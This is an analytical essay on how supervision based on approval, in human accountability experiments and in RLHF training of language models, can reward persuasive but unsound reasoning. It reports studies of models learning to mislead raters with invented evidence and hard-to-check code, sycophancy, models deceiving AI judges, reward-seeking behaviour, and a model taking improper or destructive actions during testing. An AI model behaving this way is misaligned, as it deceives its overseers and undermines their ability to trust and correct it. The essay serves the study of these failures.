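# Designing supervision so that justifiable reasoning and sound reasoning coincide

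## The gap between reasoning that can be justified and reasoning that is sound

In much supervision, one party gives reasons and another decides whether to accept them. Examiners, auditors and appeal judges work this way, as do the people whose ratings AI companies use to train chatbots. The supervisor often lacks the time or knowledge to settle the question alone, so the supervised party can succeed either by reasoning well or by finding reasons the supervisor will accept. Psychologists have run experiments on people who expect to defend their judgments, and AI researchers have met the same problem in models that learn from approval. In both fields, the practical aim is to make reasoning well the best way to satisfy the supervisor.

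Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters ten minutes each to decide whether computer programs were correct. In one exercise, customers queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each holding a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with an empty till, and the program has to work out whether the clerk can give everyone change in the order they are queuing.

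Suppose a rater gets two programs as answers to this exercise. The first is right, but it has variable names like "a" and "b", no comments, and nested conditions that the rater would have to trace by hand. The second has clear names and a short explanation: when someone pays with a 100, hand back three 25s if the till has them, and otherwise a 50 and a 25, to keep the larger notes in reserve. This rule is wrong, though it sounds prudent, because the 25s are the notes the clerk will need again. If the customers pay 25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 100 and 50, the clerk can serve them all, but the second program runs out of 25s at the last customer and answers "no". No queue of fewer than seven customers exposes the mistake, so when the rater tries four or five short queues, both programs pass, and the rater approves the one that is easy to follow.

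The first program rested on *sound reasoning*, whose steps support the conclusion and actually produced it. The second came with *justifiable reasoning*, which a given judge will accept. Justifiability depends on the judge as much as on the argument, so a good programmer with an afternoon to check the programs would probably have reversed both verdicts.

An argument can fail either of the two parts of the definition of soundness. The cinema explanation fails the first because its steps don't support its conclusion. A doctor's argument fails the second if the doctor prescribes a drug because a sales representative praised it over lunch, then defends the choice by citing a trial that does support it. Every step of the defence holds, but the defence played no part in the decision, so the doctor may well keep prescribing the drug even if the next trial has the opposite result.

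People seem to be poor at noticing this second kind of failure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates the model DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some participants also saw the reasoning text that R1 had written on the way to its answer, while others saw a defence that a different model had written afterwards. Participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the after-the-fact defences and 56.5% of the real reasoning texts.

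Sound reasoning that no judge accepts is just as easy to find. A student can write a valid proof in notation that the examiner has never seen. Wen and colleagues produced something close to this when they rewarded a model purely for right answers on a reading task. Its accuracy rose, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters tended to mark themselves unsure. (A right answer under a bad explanation isn't necessarily sound, of course. Experimenters can check whether an answer is correct far more easily than they can check what produced it, so most of the figures below use correctness as a stand-in.)

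### Training on approval

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers mostly train language models on human approval, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. The model writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. A rater, who may be a person or another model, scores the answers or picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, because raters are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training needs. In the common version the reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers fit the numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.
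4. The model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The truth of an answer affects this procedure only at step 2, and only to the extent that the rater can recognise it. In much of mathematics and programming, a developer can leave the rater out and reward answers that pass an automatic check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback from humans or AI judges remains the predominant method in other domains.

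Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. It looks like sound reasoning as defined above, and sometimes it may be. But Palod and colleagues point out that earlier studies found only a loose connection between the correctness of this text and the correctness of the answer, so an observer can't assume that the text produced the answer.

Once a model shows its steps, a supervisor can score them as well as the result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models on this basis. Under *outcome supervision* the reward model gives one score to the complete response, while under *process supervision* it scores each step in light of the steps before it. The word "outcome" can mislead, because the single score may come from a check against the known answer or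 only from a rater's overall impression.

Process supervision can catch a bad step that happened to lead to a right answer. But it takes a lot of work, because someone has to label the steps and decide whether a label means "this step is correct" or "this step makes a right final answer more likely". The survey reports that process reward models often do better at choosing among finished candidate solutions to multi-step problems. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and models sometimes learn to exploit their noisier scores. A judge also still has to accept or reject each step. In the cinema program, the faulty step sounded prudent, so a hurried rater scoring step by step might have given it full marks.

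### The approval gap

The harm that training on rater approval can do depends on how much more often raters approve a persuasive unsound answer than a sound one. This difference is the *approval gap*, d. If raters approve the sound answer 60% of the time and the unsound one 80% of the time, then d = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training pushes the model towards the unsound answer.

RLHF can turn a modest gap in approval into a large gap in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out a standard idealised account in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. Suppose the reward is the approval rate and the model has only these two answers to choose from. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the sound one by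 e^(βd), where d is the wrong answer's approval rate minus the sound one's. With d = 0.2 and β = 10, a value picked only for illustration, that factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that gave the wrong answer one time in ten before training would give it about 45% of the time afterwards. If d were −0.2, the same training would cut the wrong answer to about 1.5%.

A rater can be quite good on average and still have a positive d. Most wrong answers are clumsy, and raters reject them. The gap concerns persuasive wrong answers, which reinforcement learning makes more common if raters score them highest.

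Real values of d are hard to find, but the figures from Palod and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In each condition, 25 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for accuracy. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones. People who saw answers with a one-sided defence accepted 58.0% of the wrong ones. Comparing the defended wrong answers with the undefended right ones gives a d of about −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero with roughly a hundred judgments per side. When the right answers also had a defence, people accepted 74.0% of them, and d fell to −0.16. By design, these participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and better-informed raters would presumably do better.

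Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, which is closely related to the approval gap. They proved that under weak training pressure, whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers receive the higher average reward. To see how often agreeing answers are favored, they took questions in which the user suggests a false answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing the number of responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

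Two details of the proof affect the use of d in practice. Under strong pressure, a few wrong answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction that the averages predict. And if the model almost never produces the wrong answer before training, there is little for training to amplify. The experiment also suggests that an overall d is a crude guide, because the gap could have the wrong sign on a third of the questions even when the average is favorable.

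### Wen et al. and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary approval training makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long story (about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, on average), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each one.

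| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF. They weren't putting in less effort, since on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before RLHF. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters could check only by running small tests, which it passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the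 benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy for raters to find.

These results come from models of about seven billion parameters, small and old by current standards, and other researchers have since challenged the training set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the reading task gave the reward model none of the story text and gave the model being trained only the first 480 or so tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They also tried a newer model that wrote a chain of thought before answering, and gave both it and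 the reward model the full story. In that set-up, training with the general-purpose reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Wen's group replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

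The second half of that reply is partly right, since a person with three minutes to read a long story is not much better placed than a judge who never saw it. But a shortage of rater time doesn't explain why the model should also be unable to read the story, and a model that cannot work out the right answer can only learn to sound right. The evidence from Chandna and colleagues is also limited, since they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they reinstated the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt how far standard training leads models to do so.

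The error rates in the table are probably best read as a record of what happened with those particular models when honesty did almost nothing to earn the reward. In the rerun, where the judge and the model could both read the story, the model could earn the reward by being right.

Later evidence on whether approval training misleads people in practice is mixed. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, since Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, found that models trained against such judges can reach high scores by deceiving them. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read arguments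 on political issues from models at different stages of training. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no measurable additional effect. This is some evidence that preference training doesn't always make models more persuasive, but the experiment measured shifts in opinion on questions without a right answer, so it provides little evidence about whether raters accept errors.

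Sufficiently thorough expert review would close the gap. Wen and colleagues describe the ideal reward as the verdict of experts with no time limit, but note that it costs too much to use at scale. If such a panel judged every answer, d would presumably be negative nearly everywhere. When d is zero, approval no longer pushes the model towards the persuasive error, and when d is negative, approval pushes it towards the sound answer. The design problem is to make d zero or negative at a cost the supervisor can afford, especially on questions where the model can produce a persuasive wrong answer.

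## What experiments on accountable people found

Psychologists have studied the human version of this design problem since the 1970s. They use the term *accountability* for the expectation of having to explain or defend a judgment to someone whose opinion matters. In a typical experiment, two groups make the same judgment, and the experimenter tells only one group that its members will have to justify it afterwards.

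People who are held accountable sometimes think harder and do better. But Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the early experiments, said in an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

The best-known account of the exceptions comes from Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of the experiments up to that point. They concluded that accountability improves thinking when:

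- people learn that they will have to justify a judgment before they make it
- they don't know the audience's views
- the audience is well informed
- the audience is interested in accuracy
- the audience has a legitimate reason to ask

(They also thought it better to ask how people reached a judgment than how it turned out, though later studies give a more mixed picture.)

Each of these conditions removes an easy way of satisfying the audience. Suppose a loan officer has to defend her decisions to a credit committee. If she knows the committee wants to lend more this year, she can approve a borderline application and expect few questions. If she has already approved it and can't take the decision back, she will look for reasons why it was right. A committee that knows little about lending might accept any confident story, and one that only cares about its targets might not check the story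 at all. If she thinks the committee has no business asking, she may stop trying or insist on her view all the more. Beck quotes the review on both of these reactions to an illegitimate audience. But if the committee is competent, wants the right answer, and has leanings she can't guess, her best preparation is to work out whether the borrower will repay.

Tetlock's explanation, the social contingency model, assumes that people want approval and prefer to get it with little mental effort. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga describes it as still the most influential theory of accountability in psychology. According to the model, people who know what the audience thinks move towards that view, because this is the easiest way to win approval. People who don't know look for objections to their own view before they state it, in case a critic raises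 them. Tetlock calls this *preemptive self-criticism*. People who have already committed themselves mostly collect reasons why they are right, which he calls *defensive bolstering*.

### Thinking before and after taking a stand

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all of these predictions in one experiment. They asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and tuition charges at the University of California. They assigned each person at random to one of four audiences:

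- **No audience.** The experimenters promised complete confidentiality and said that researchers at another institution would analyse the answers.
- **Unknown views.** Participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, in a taped discussion.
- **Liberal.** Participants expected the same discussion, and learned that their partner held consistently liberal views.
- **Conservative.** The partner held the opposite views.

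Participants rated each policy on scales such as "unfair" to "fair" and had five minutes to write down their thoughts. Some wrote first, and the rest rated first. The ratings were meant for the discussion partner, but the written thoughts were confidential, even for people who expected a discussion.

Two coders scored the thoughts for *integrative complexity*, which runs from 1 to 7 and measures how many sides of a question a person sees and how well they connect them. One participant earned a 1 for calling capital punishment barbaric and not seeing why some people had trouble understanding this. Another earned a 3 for feeling that some crimes deserved the death penalty but worrying about executing an innocent person. To earn a 5, participants had to relate the considerations to each other, for instance by explaining how victims and criminals see the question and then saying when the penalty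 would be justified.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Stated attitude, thoughts first | Stated attitude, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

*Complexity runs from 1 to 7. Attitudes run from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal).*

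When people wrote before taking a stand, an audience with unknown views raised the complexity score of their writing from 1.56 to 2.05. Based on the reported test statistic, this is an increase of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. The increase looks smaller on the scale itself. A 2 means that someone hints at a second consideration, perhaps with a qualifier, so the average participant in the best condition was still some way from setting out both sides. Neither audience with known views reliably raised the score.

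When people took a stand first, expecting to defend it lowered complexity instead, from 1.64 with no audience to 1.39 with an unknown audience. People with no audience did not simplify their thoughts after rating the policies (1.64, against 1.56 for those who wrote first), although the researchers had expected even a private commitment to make people more one-sided. Defensive bolstering appeared only when people had committed to a position and expected to defend it.

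Everyone in this experiment who had an audience knew about the discussion before rating anything, but the people who bolstered had no set time to think before they committed themselves. An early announcement probably still matters. In another of Tetlock's experiments, on a legal decision, accountability reduced the excessive influence of the evidence that came first, but according to Sluga, it did so only if participants knew before they started on the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. So it may not be enough for a supervisor to announce a review in advance if the form requires the conclusion before the reasons.

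The low scores in the stand-first groups also don't prove that these people decided badly, because the scores measure what people wrote after deciding, and nobody recorded what they thought beforehand. A safer conclusion is that reasons collected after a decision are a poor guide to the considerations against it, at least when the person expects to defend the decision.

### Moving towards a known audience

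People who wrote first also adjusted the opinions they gave to suit the audience. The average rating was 5.49 among those who expected a liberal partner, 4.80 among those with no audience, and 4.37 among those who expected a conservative partner. It is unsurprising that people shift what they say to someone they are about to meet, and they may have changed only their answers, not their minds.

The confidential notes suggest that people's thoughts shifted too. People with no audience listed an average of 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those expecting a liberal partner listed 2.00 and 0.49, and those expecting a conservative one listed 1.49 and 0.93. When Tetlock and colleagues controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on stated attitudes became much smaller, though it did not disappear. Attitudes also did not shift among people who rated them before writing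 the notes. If people had been adjusting automatically to their expected partner, they should have done so in either order. The researchers concluded that participants had tried to imagine how their partner saw the issue and had worked some of this into their own view.

A less charitable interpretation is that people used the notes to rehearse for the discussion. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band" shifts, where people adopt views closer to their audience's and return to their own once the audience has gone. The experiment can't show whether the changes lasted, because attitudes were measured only while people still expected to talk to someone.

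On either interpretation, conformity would be hard for a supervisor to detect, because participants' private notes shifted in the same direction as their stated opinions. A participant's thoughts may well have produced the conclusion, which is half of what sound reasoning requires, but the choice of thoughts depended on the expected audience.

An audience that people expect to disagree with them may prompt some of the same two-sided thinking as an unknown one. The researchers also measured the share of each person's thoughts that fell on the dominant side of the issue, which was 0.75 for people with an unknown audience, 0.74 for those facing a conservative, and 0.82 for those with no audience or a liberal one. Most participants leaned liberal, so a conservative partner gave them an obvious set of objections to think about. The drawback was that participants facing a conservative also moved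 their stated opinions to the right.

(Accountability was not very comfortable for the participants. On a seven-point scale, accountable people rated their nervousness at 4.30, against 3.11 for the others. They also reported having more fun.)

### From complex thinking to correct answers

These findings don't show whether the more complex thinkers reasoned better. Capital punishment is a question with no agreed correct answer, and the coders scored the structure of people's thoughts without judging their merit. Someone who lists a weak consideration on each side scores higher than someone who gives a single decisive one.

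Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with correct answers. Participants predicted how other people had responded to a personality test and stated their confidence in each prediction. According to Tetlock and Boettger's summary in *Accountability* (1989), people who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and their confidence was more realistic. In this task, more complex thinking statistically accounted for both improvements.

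Raising the stakes doesn't seem to have the same effect as accountability. Tetlock and colleagues report that making a judgment task more important has made people more overconfident, whereas accountability made them less so. Perhaps people try harder at what they were already doing when a task is important, but look for what they missed when they expect to be questioned. The two findings don't establish this explanation.

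The early successes may also have been partly due to the choice of tasks. Most of the tasks tested mistakes people make by considering too little, such as sticking with a first impression or overlooking answers that don't fit the pattern. Tetlock and Boettger wanted to see what accountability does when people are at risk of considering too much.

In one experiment, 160 undergraduates read a description of a student, Robert, and predicted his grade average. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that Robert described himself as cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these extra facts useless for the prediction. The instructions gave the average at Berkeley as about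 3.0, which participants were to predict if they found nothing useful in the description. The accountable participants expected a taped interview about the kinds of information people use when they form impressions of others.

| | Hours of study only | Hours of study plus irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |

*Average distance of the prediction from 3.0, in grade points.*

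Irrelevant facts moved everyone's predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*, but they moved accountable people's predictions much further. Accountable participants told only that Robert studied 31 hours a week would have put him at about 3.6. Once they also knew about the tennis and the cheerfulness, they expected him to be barely better than average. The same participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale. Irrelevant facts moved the accountable group's average judgment from 2.55 points away from the midpoint to 0.45, and the other group's only from 2.35 to 1.45.

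Accountable people's other predictions suggest that they made more use of all the information they had, good or bad, rather than just playing safe by staying near the middle. When they knew only how many hours a student studied, they were as willing to make an extreme prediction as anyone else. When further facts pointed the same way, for instance that Robert studied a lot and also loved his courses, their predictions were more extreme than those of unaccountable people (0.78 from the average, against 0.67). When the further facts pointed the other way, their predictions were more moderate.

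Participants' notes from this experiment show how they used the irrelevant facts about Robert. One took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third thought the sport showed high energy, which would help him. Among people who read the irrelevant facts, complexity scores averaged 2.10 with accountability and 1.50 without. Anyone using complexity to measure good reasoning would have concluded that the accountable group was doing better.

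Robert wasn't real, so the predictions couldn't be compared with his grades, and it takes an argument to call dilution a mistake. Tetlock and Boettger argue that a good predictor doesn't become less useful when useless facts accompany it. They add that people show the same effect in experiments with marbles and urns, where it is clearly an error because there is a well-defined right answer. A participant could reply that experimenters don't usually provide facts for no reason, but this defence is weaker here because the instructions included a warning that the information might not be useful. However, the participants also expected an interview about the information they had used, and an interviewer seems much more likely to ask why someone had ignored half the description than to complain that they had taken all of it into account.

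On this view, accountable people prepared for the questions they expected, and being thorough helped them answer those questions more than picking out the relevant facts did. A supervisor who wants people to ignore irrelevant facts would probably have to ask why each consideration matters, as well as whether anything is missing.

Other studies also found that accountability can improve or worsen judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists results in which accountability made people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously and reduced their tendency to overrate themselves. It also lists studies in which accountability made people more averse to risk or more easily swayed by plausible but wrong arguments. Hall (2015) adds increased age stereotyping to the harmful effects. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional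 Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003), Lerner and Tetlock proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it, or makes it worse.

### When people know what counts as a good procedure

Participants in these experiments usually had little idea what their audience would regard as good reasoning. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, think this might explain much of the benefit. Someone who doesn't know the standard has to consider the question from several sides to prepare an argument that would convince almost anybody. Real organisations, however, teach their members what a good procedure is through rules, training and the example of colleagues. Employees can then avoid blame by following the approved procedure, or seeming to, even if it is a bad one. Patil and colleagues suggest that process accountability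 could make people's judgment worse in such organisations.

Tetlock and Mellers reproduce the analytic standards that a 2007 directive set for US intelligence agencies. These include expressing uncertainty properly, arguing logically, and incorporating "alternative analysis where appropriate". The standards are sensible, but a reviewer who finds a section on alternative explanations can't easily tell whether the analyst considered them before reaching a conclusion or added them afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such rules can decay into rituals for deflecting outside critics, and that analysts may put their effort into convincing superiors of their rigour rather than understanding the world.

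The objection affects what it means for an audience's views to be unknown, because a supervisor can hide which conclusion she prefers and still reveal what kind of argument she rewards. In the experiments, people usually knew neither, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit would remain if they knew only what kind of argument was rewarded.

Patil and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, brought account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies into a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information, and its effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Sluga describes a similar problem with performance reviews. Managers who are accountable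 to the employees they rate tend to rate them too generously, and it is impossible to hide from managers that employees like high ratings. One remedy is to make managers also answer to a second audience with different preferences, such as a committee that compares ratings across managers.

Patil and colleagues also complain that instructions convey respect or suspicion to participants as well as information. "We ask that you explain" is a request, while "you will be required to explain" sounds more like a summons, and people may react differently to the two. This mainly complicates comparisons between different kinds of accountability, but two experiments with nominally the same unknown audience could also get different results because of a few words in the script.

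Sluga is less troubled by the differences between laboratories and offices. He argues that if a feature of accountability works in the laboratory and organisations could copy it, its absence from present practice is a reason to try it. His argument seems right for a reviewer's opinions, which an organisation can often conceal. It works less well for standards, because people have a fair claim to know the rules they have to meet, and employees would presumably work out unpublished ones after a few rounds of review.

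### How strong the evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that people think in a more balanced way if they reason before committing themselves and can't guess the audience's views. The groups in the 1989 experiment on political opinions had about 40 people each, and the main differences were too large to be easily explained by chance. The evidence that this produces better answers is weaker and depends on the task, as Robert's case shows. Neither of the 1989 experiments varied whether the audience was well informed, legitimate or interested in accuracy, so they offer no direct support for those conditions.

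*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The number of experiments doesn't measure how large the effects are. The most frequent finding is that accountable people take longer over their decisions. This is a sign of effort but not necessarily of sound reasoning, since the participants who drew conclusions from Robert's tennis were also making an effort.

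Sluga surveys the experiments since 1999 and finds most of them encouraging. Many followed the advice in Lerner and Tetlock's review, telling participants early that they would be held accountable and hiding the audience's views from them. Researchers have tested this approach on biases in negotiation, on loss aversion, and on auditors and salespeople who bend new information to suit the option they already favour. An experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, was closer to working life because it included professional regulators as well as students. They made a judgment from conflicting and incomplete information, and accountability improved their recall and protected them from giving too much weight to what they read last. But the context was again ambiguous, so the result probably doesn't answer the objection about published standards.

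The evidence on bolstering includes long-cited experiments in which accountable people stuck with a failing course of action. In a 1979 business simulation that Tetlock and colleagues describe, people put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. But Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to reproduce the effect of accountability on such decisions. This doesn't directly undermine the finding that people write one-sided reasons once they have taken a stand, since writing such reasons is different from continuing to invest in a failing policy. It does make it less certain that the one-sided reasons lead to worse decisions afterwards.

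Independent replication matters here because so much of the early work comes from one group. Tetlock co-authored both 1989 experiments, the study of personality predictions, and the 1999 review. He also co-authored the objection about vague standards, so he is hardly overselling the results, but his caution does not replace replication by other researchers.

Workplace tests are even scarcer for some of the uses of accountability that people propose most often. People often recommend accountability to reduce discrimination, but *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reports that no earlier field experiment had tested whether it does so at work.

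## Which lessons carry over from people to trained models

A loan officer facing a credit committee guesses what its members will ask and prepares for it. A language model trained on approval doesn't need this foresight. After enough rounds of scoring and adjustment, its outputs may very closely match what its raters approve of, even if nothing in the model represents a rater.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, build this possibility into their definitions. They use *grader* for whatever scores a model's outputs, and call a model *reward-seeking* only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose raters like answers that begin by praising the question. One model might praise every question out of habit, even after the user asks it to stop. Another, like the loan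 officer, might do it because it expects a higher score, and stop once it learns that the current grader finds praise irritating. The two could earn the same rewards throughout training, so a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone which one they had.

### How unknown views wear off

In Tetlock's experiments, people faced one audience on one occasion. Those who didn't know its views at the start still didn't know them when they gave their opinions. A model in training gets many scores, and each one carries a little information about the rater.

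Suppose a rater slightly prefers caution and picks the more cautious of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. One verdict reveals almost nothing about this preference. Over 400 verdicts, she would choose the cautious answer about 220 times, while a neutral rater would choose it 200 times, give or take 10. Over 10,000 verdicts, the figures are 5,500 and 5,000, give or take 50, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

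Training can then amplify this preference for cautious answers. A reward model fitted to these verdicts gives the cautious answer a reward about 0.2 higher than the bold one, since σ(0.2) is roughly 0.55. In the idealised account from Shapira and colleagues, with β again at 10, a model that wrote cautious and bold answers equally often before training would write cautious ones 88% of the time afterwards. The calculation does not depend on the model knowing there is a rater.

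Telling a model nothing about its raters therefore doesn't have the same effect as telling the participants nothing about their audience. The model picks up the raters' standards even if nobody explains them, which makes training a more extreme case of the problem that Patil and colleagues saw in organisations. Raters' views can stay unknown only if they vary in ways the model can't predict from the prompt, and even then the model can learn whatever the raters have in common.

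### Embarrassment and commitment

In people, discomfort may contribute to preemptive self-criticism. In the experiment on political opinions by Tetlock and colleagues, accountable participants felt more embarrassed than the others. More socially anxious participants wrote more complex thoughts if they wrote for an unknown audience before taking a stand, but simpler ones if they had already taken a stand and expected to meet a conservative. These correlations were exploratory, with a size of about 0.4 in groups of about 40. The paper prints both with a minus sign but describes opposite effects, so one sign is presumably a misprint. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement* reports an experiment on a related mechanism, in which expecting to be evaluated drew people's attention to their weaknesses and so made them less flattering about themselves.

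A low reward arrives after the model has written the answer, and it only changes the model's parameters. For anything like embarrassment to affect the answer during writing, the model would have to represent a bad reception in advance and change its answer because of it.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *White-Box Interpretability*. Researchers found that internal features they had labelled guilt and shame were active while the model used improper workarounds on files. Artificially strengthening patterns associated with negative emotions led the model to take fewer destructive actions, and strengthening positive ones led it to take more. These results concern whether a model holds back from an action, and don't show a model checking its own argument for flaws because it expects criticism.

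A counterpart to commitment is easier to find. A language model writes its text in order, so an answer given first becomes part of the input to the explanation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people bolster because they don't want to seem to lack the courage of their convictions. A model could do the same without that motive. If raters mark down explanations that contradict the answer, training makes consistent explanations more common, and most of the text that models first learn from is already self-consistent. This may even make models worse than people in one respect. People who took a stand in private didn't become more one-sided, but a model might defend an answer it has already written whether or not anyone will score the defence.

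### The mechanism claim and the incentive claim

Someone who recommends hiding raters' views from a model because it worked on students could be making either of two claims. The *mechanism claim* is that a model would respond for the same reasons as a person, by expecting objections and examining its own reasoning to head them off. The *incentive claim* is only that if training doesn't reward conforming to the judge, it will favour some other behaviour that it does reward.

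The mechanism claim rests on four assumptions about a model, any of which could be false: that it represents a judge, is uncertain about the judge's views, has something like a stake in the judge's reaction, and responds to the uncertainty by looking for its own mistakes.

The incentive claim doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. It requires training to make higher-scoring answers more common, which the algorithm is designed to do. For training to produce sound reasoning, sound answers must also score higher than the alternatives, and the model must produce some sound answers for training to reinforce. These assumptions are much weaker, and a supervisor can test them by comparing scores on questions with known answers.

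They can still fail, because the "something else" might not be sound reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues considered whether people with an unknown audience would move to the middle of each scale to avoid sharp disagreement. Their participants hardly did this, but a model might if raters on both sides of a question tolerate vague answers and mark down definite ones they disagree with. Removing the reward for conformity helps only if sound answers also outscore vague ones and any other trick the model produces.

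Some advice from psychology loses its original justification if the incentive claim is right. Patil and colleagues describe a theory of why judging people on their process often works better than judging them on their results. In this theory, being judged on results causes so much stress that thinking becomes rigid, while people judged on process feel safe as long as they follow a defensible procedure. There is no reason to think scoring a model's steps reassures it. If process supervision helps models, a simpler explanation is that scores for individual steps contain more information about where the errors are.

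In Beck's interview (Government Executive, 2017), Tetlock said that people need to respect the audience they answer to. This lesson doesn't carry over to trained models, because the training algorithm makes the same adjustment for a given reward whether or not the model has any view of the rater.

| In people | In model training | What the counterpart must assume |
|---|---|---|
| They expect to justify a judgment before making it | The model writes its reasoning before its answer | The answer depends on the reasoning text |
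| They don't know the audience's views | Raters vary, and the prompt doesn't identify them | Raters don't share a bias, and vague answers don't satisfy them all |
| The audience is well informed | Raters have expertise, time and tools | Raters can then spot persuasive errors |
| The audience wants accuracy | Developers pay raters for correct verdicts, or score some answers by outcomes | Someone can eventually find out the right answer |
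| They respect the audience | None is obvious | The same reward would have to work differently depending on its source |
| They want to avoid embarrassment | Raters mark down answers that overlook an objection | Raters notice what is missing |
| Their notes are confidential | The chain of thought stays out of the reward | Rewarding the answers doesn't also distort the reasoning |

### Whether models represent their graders

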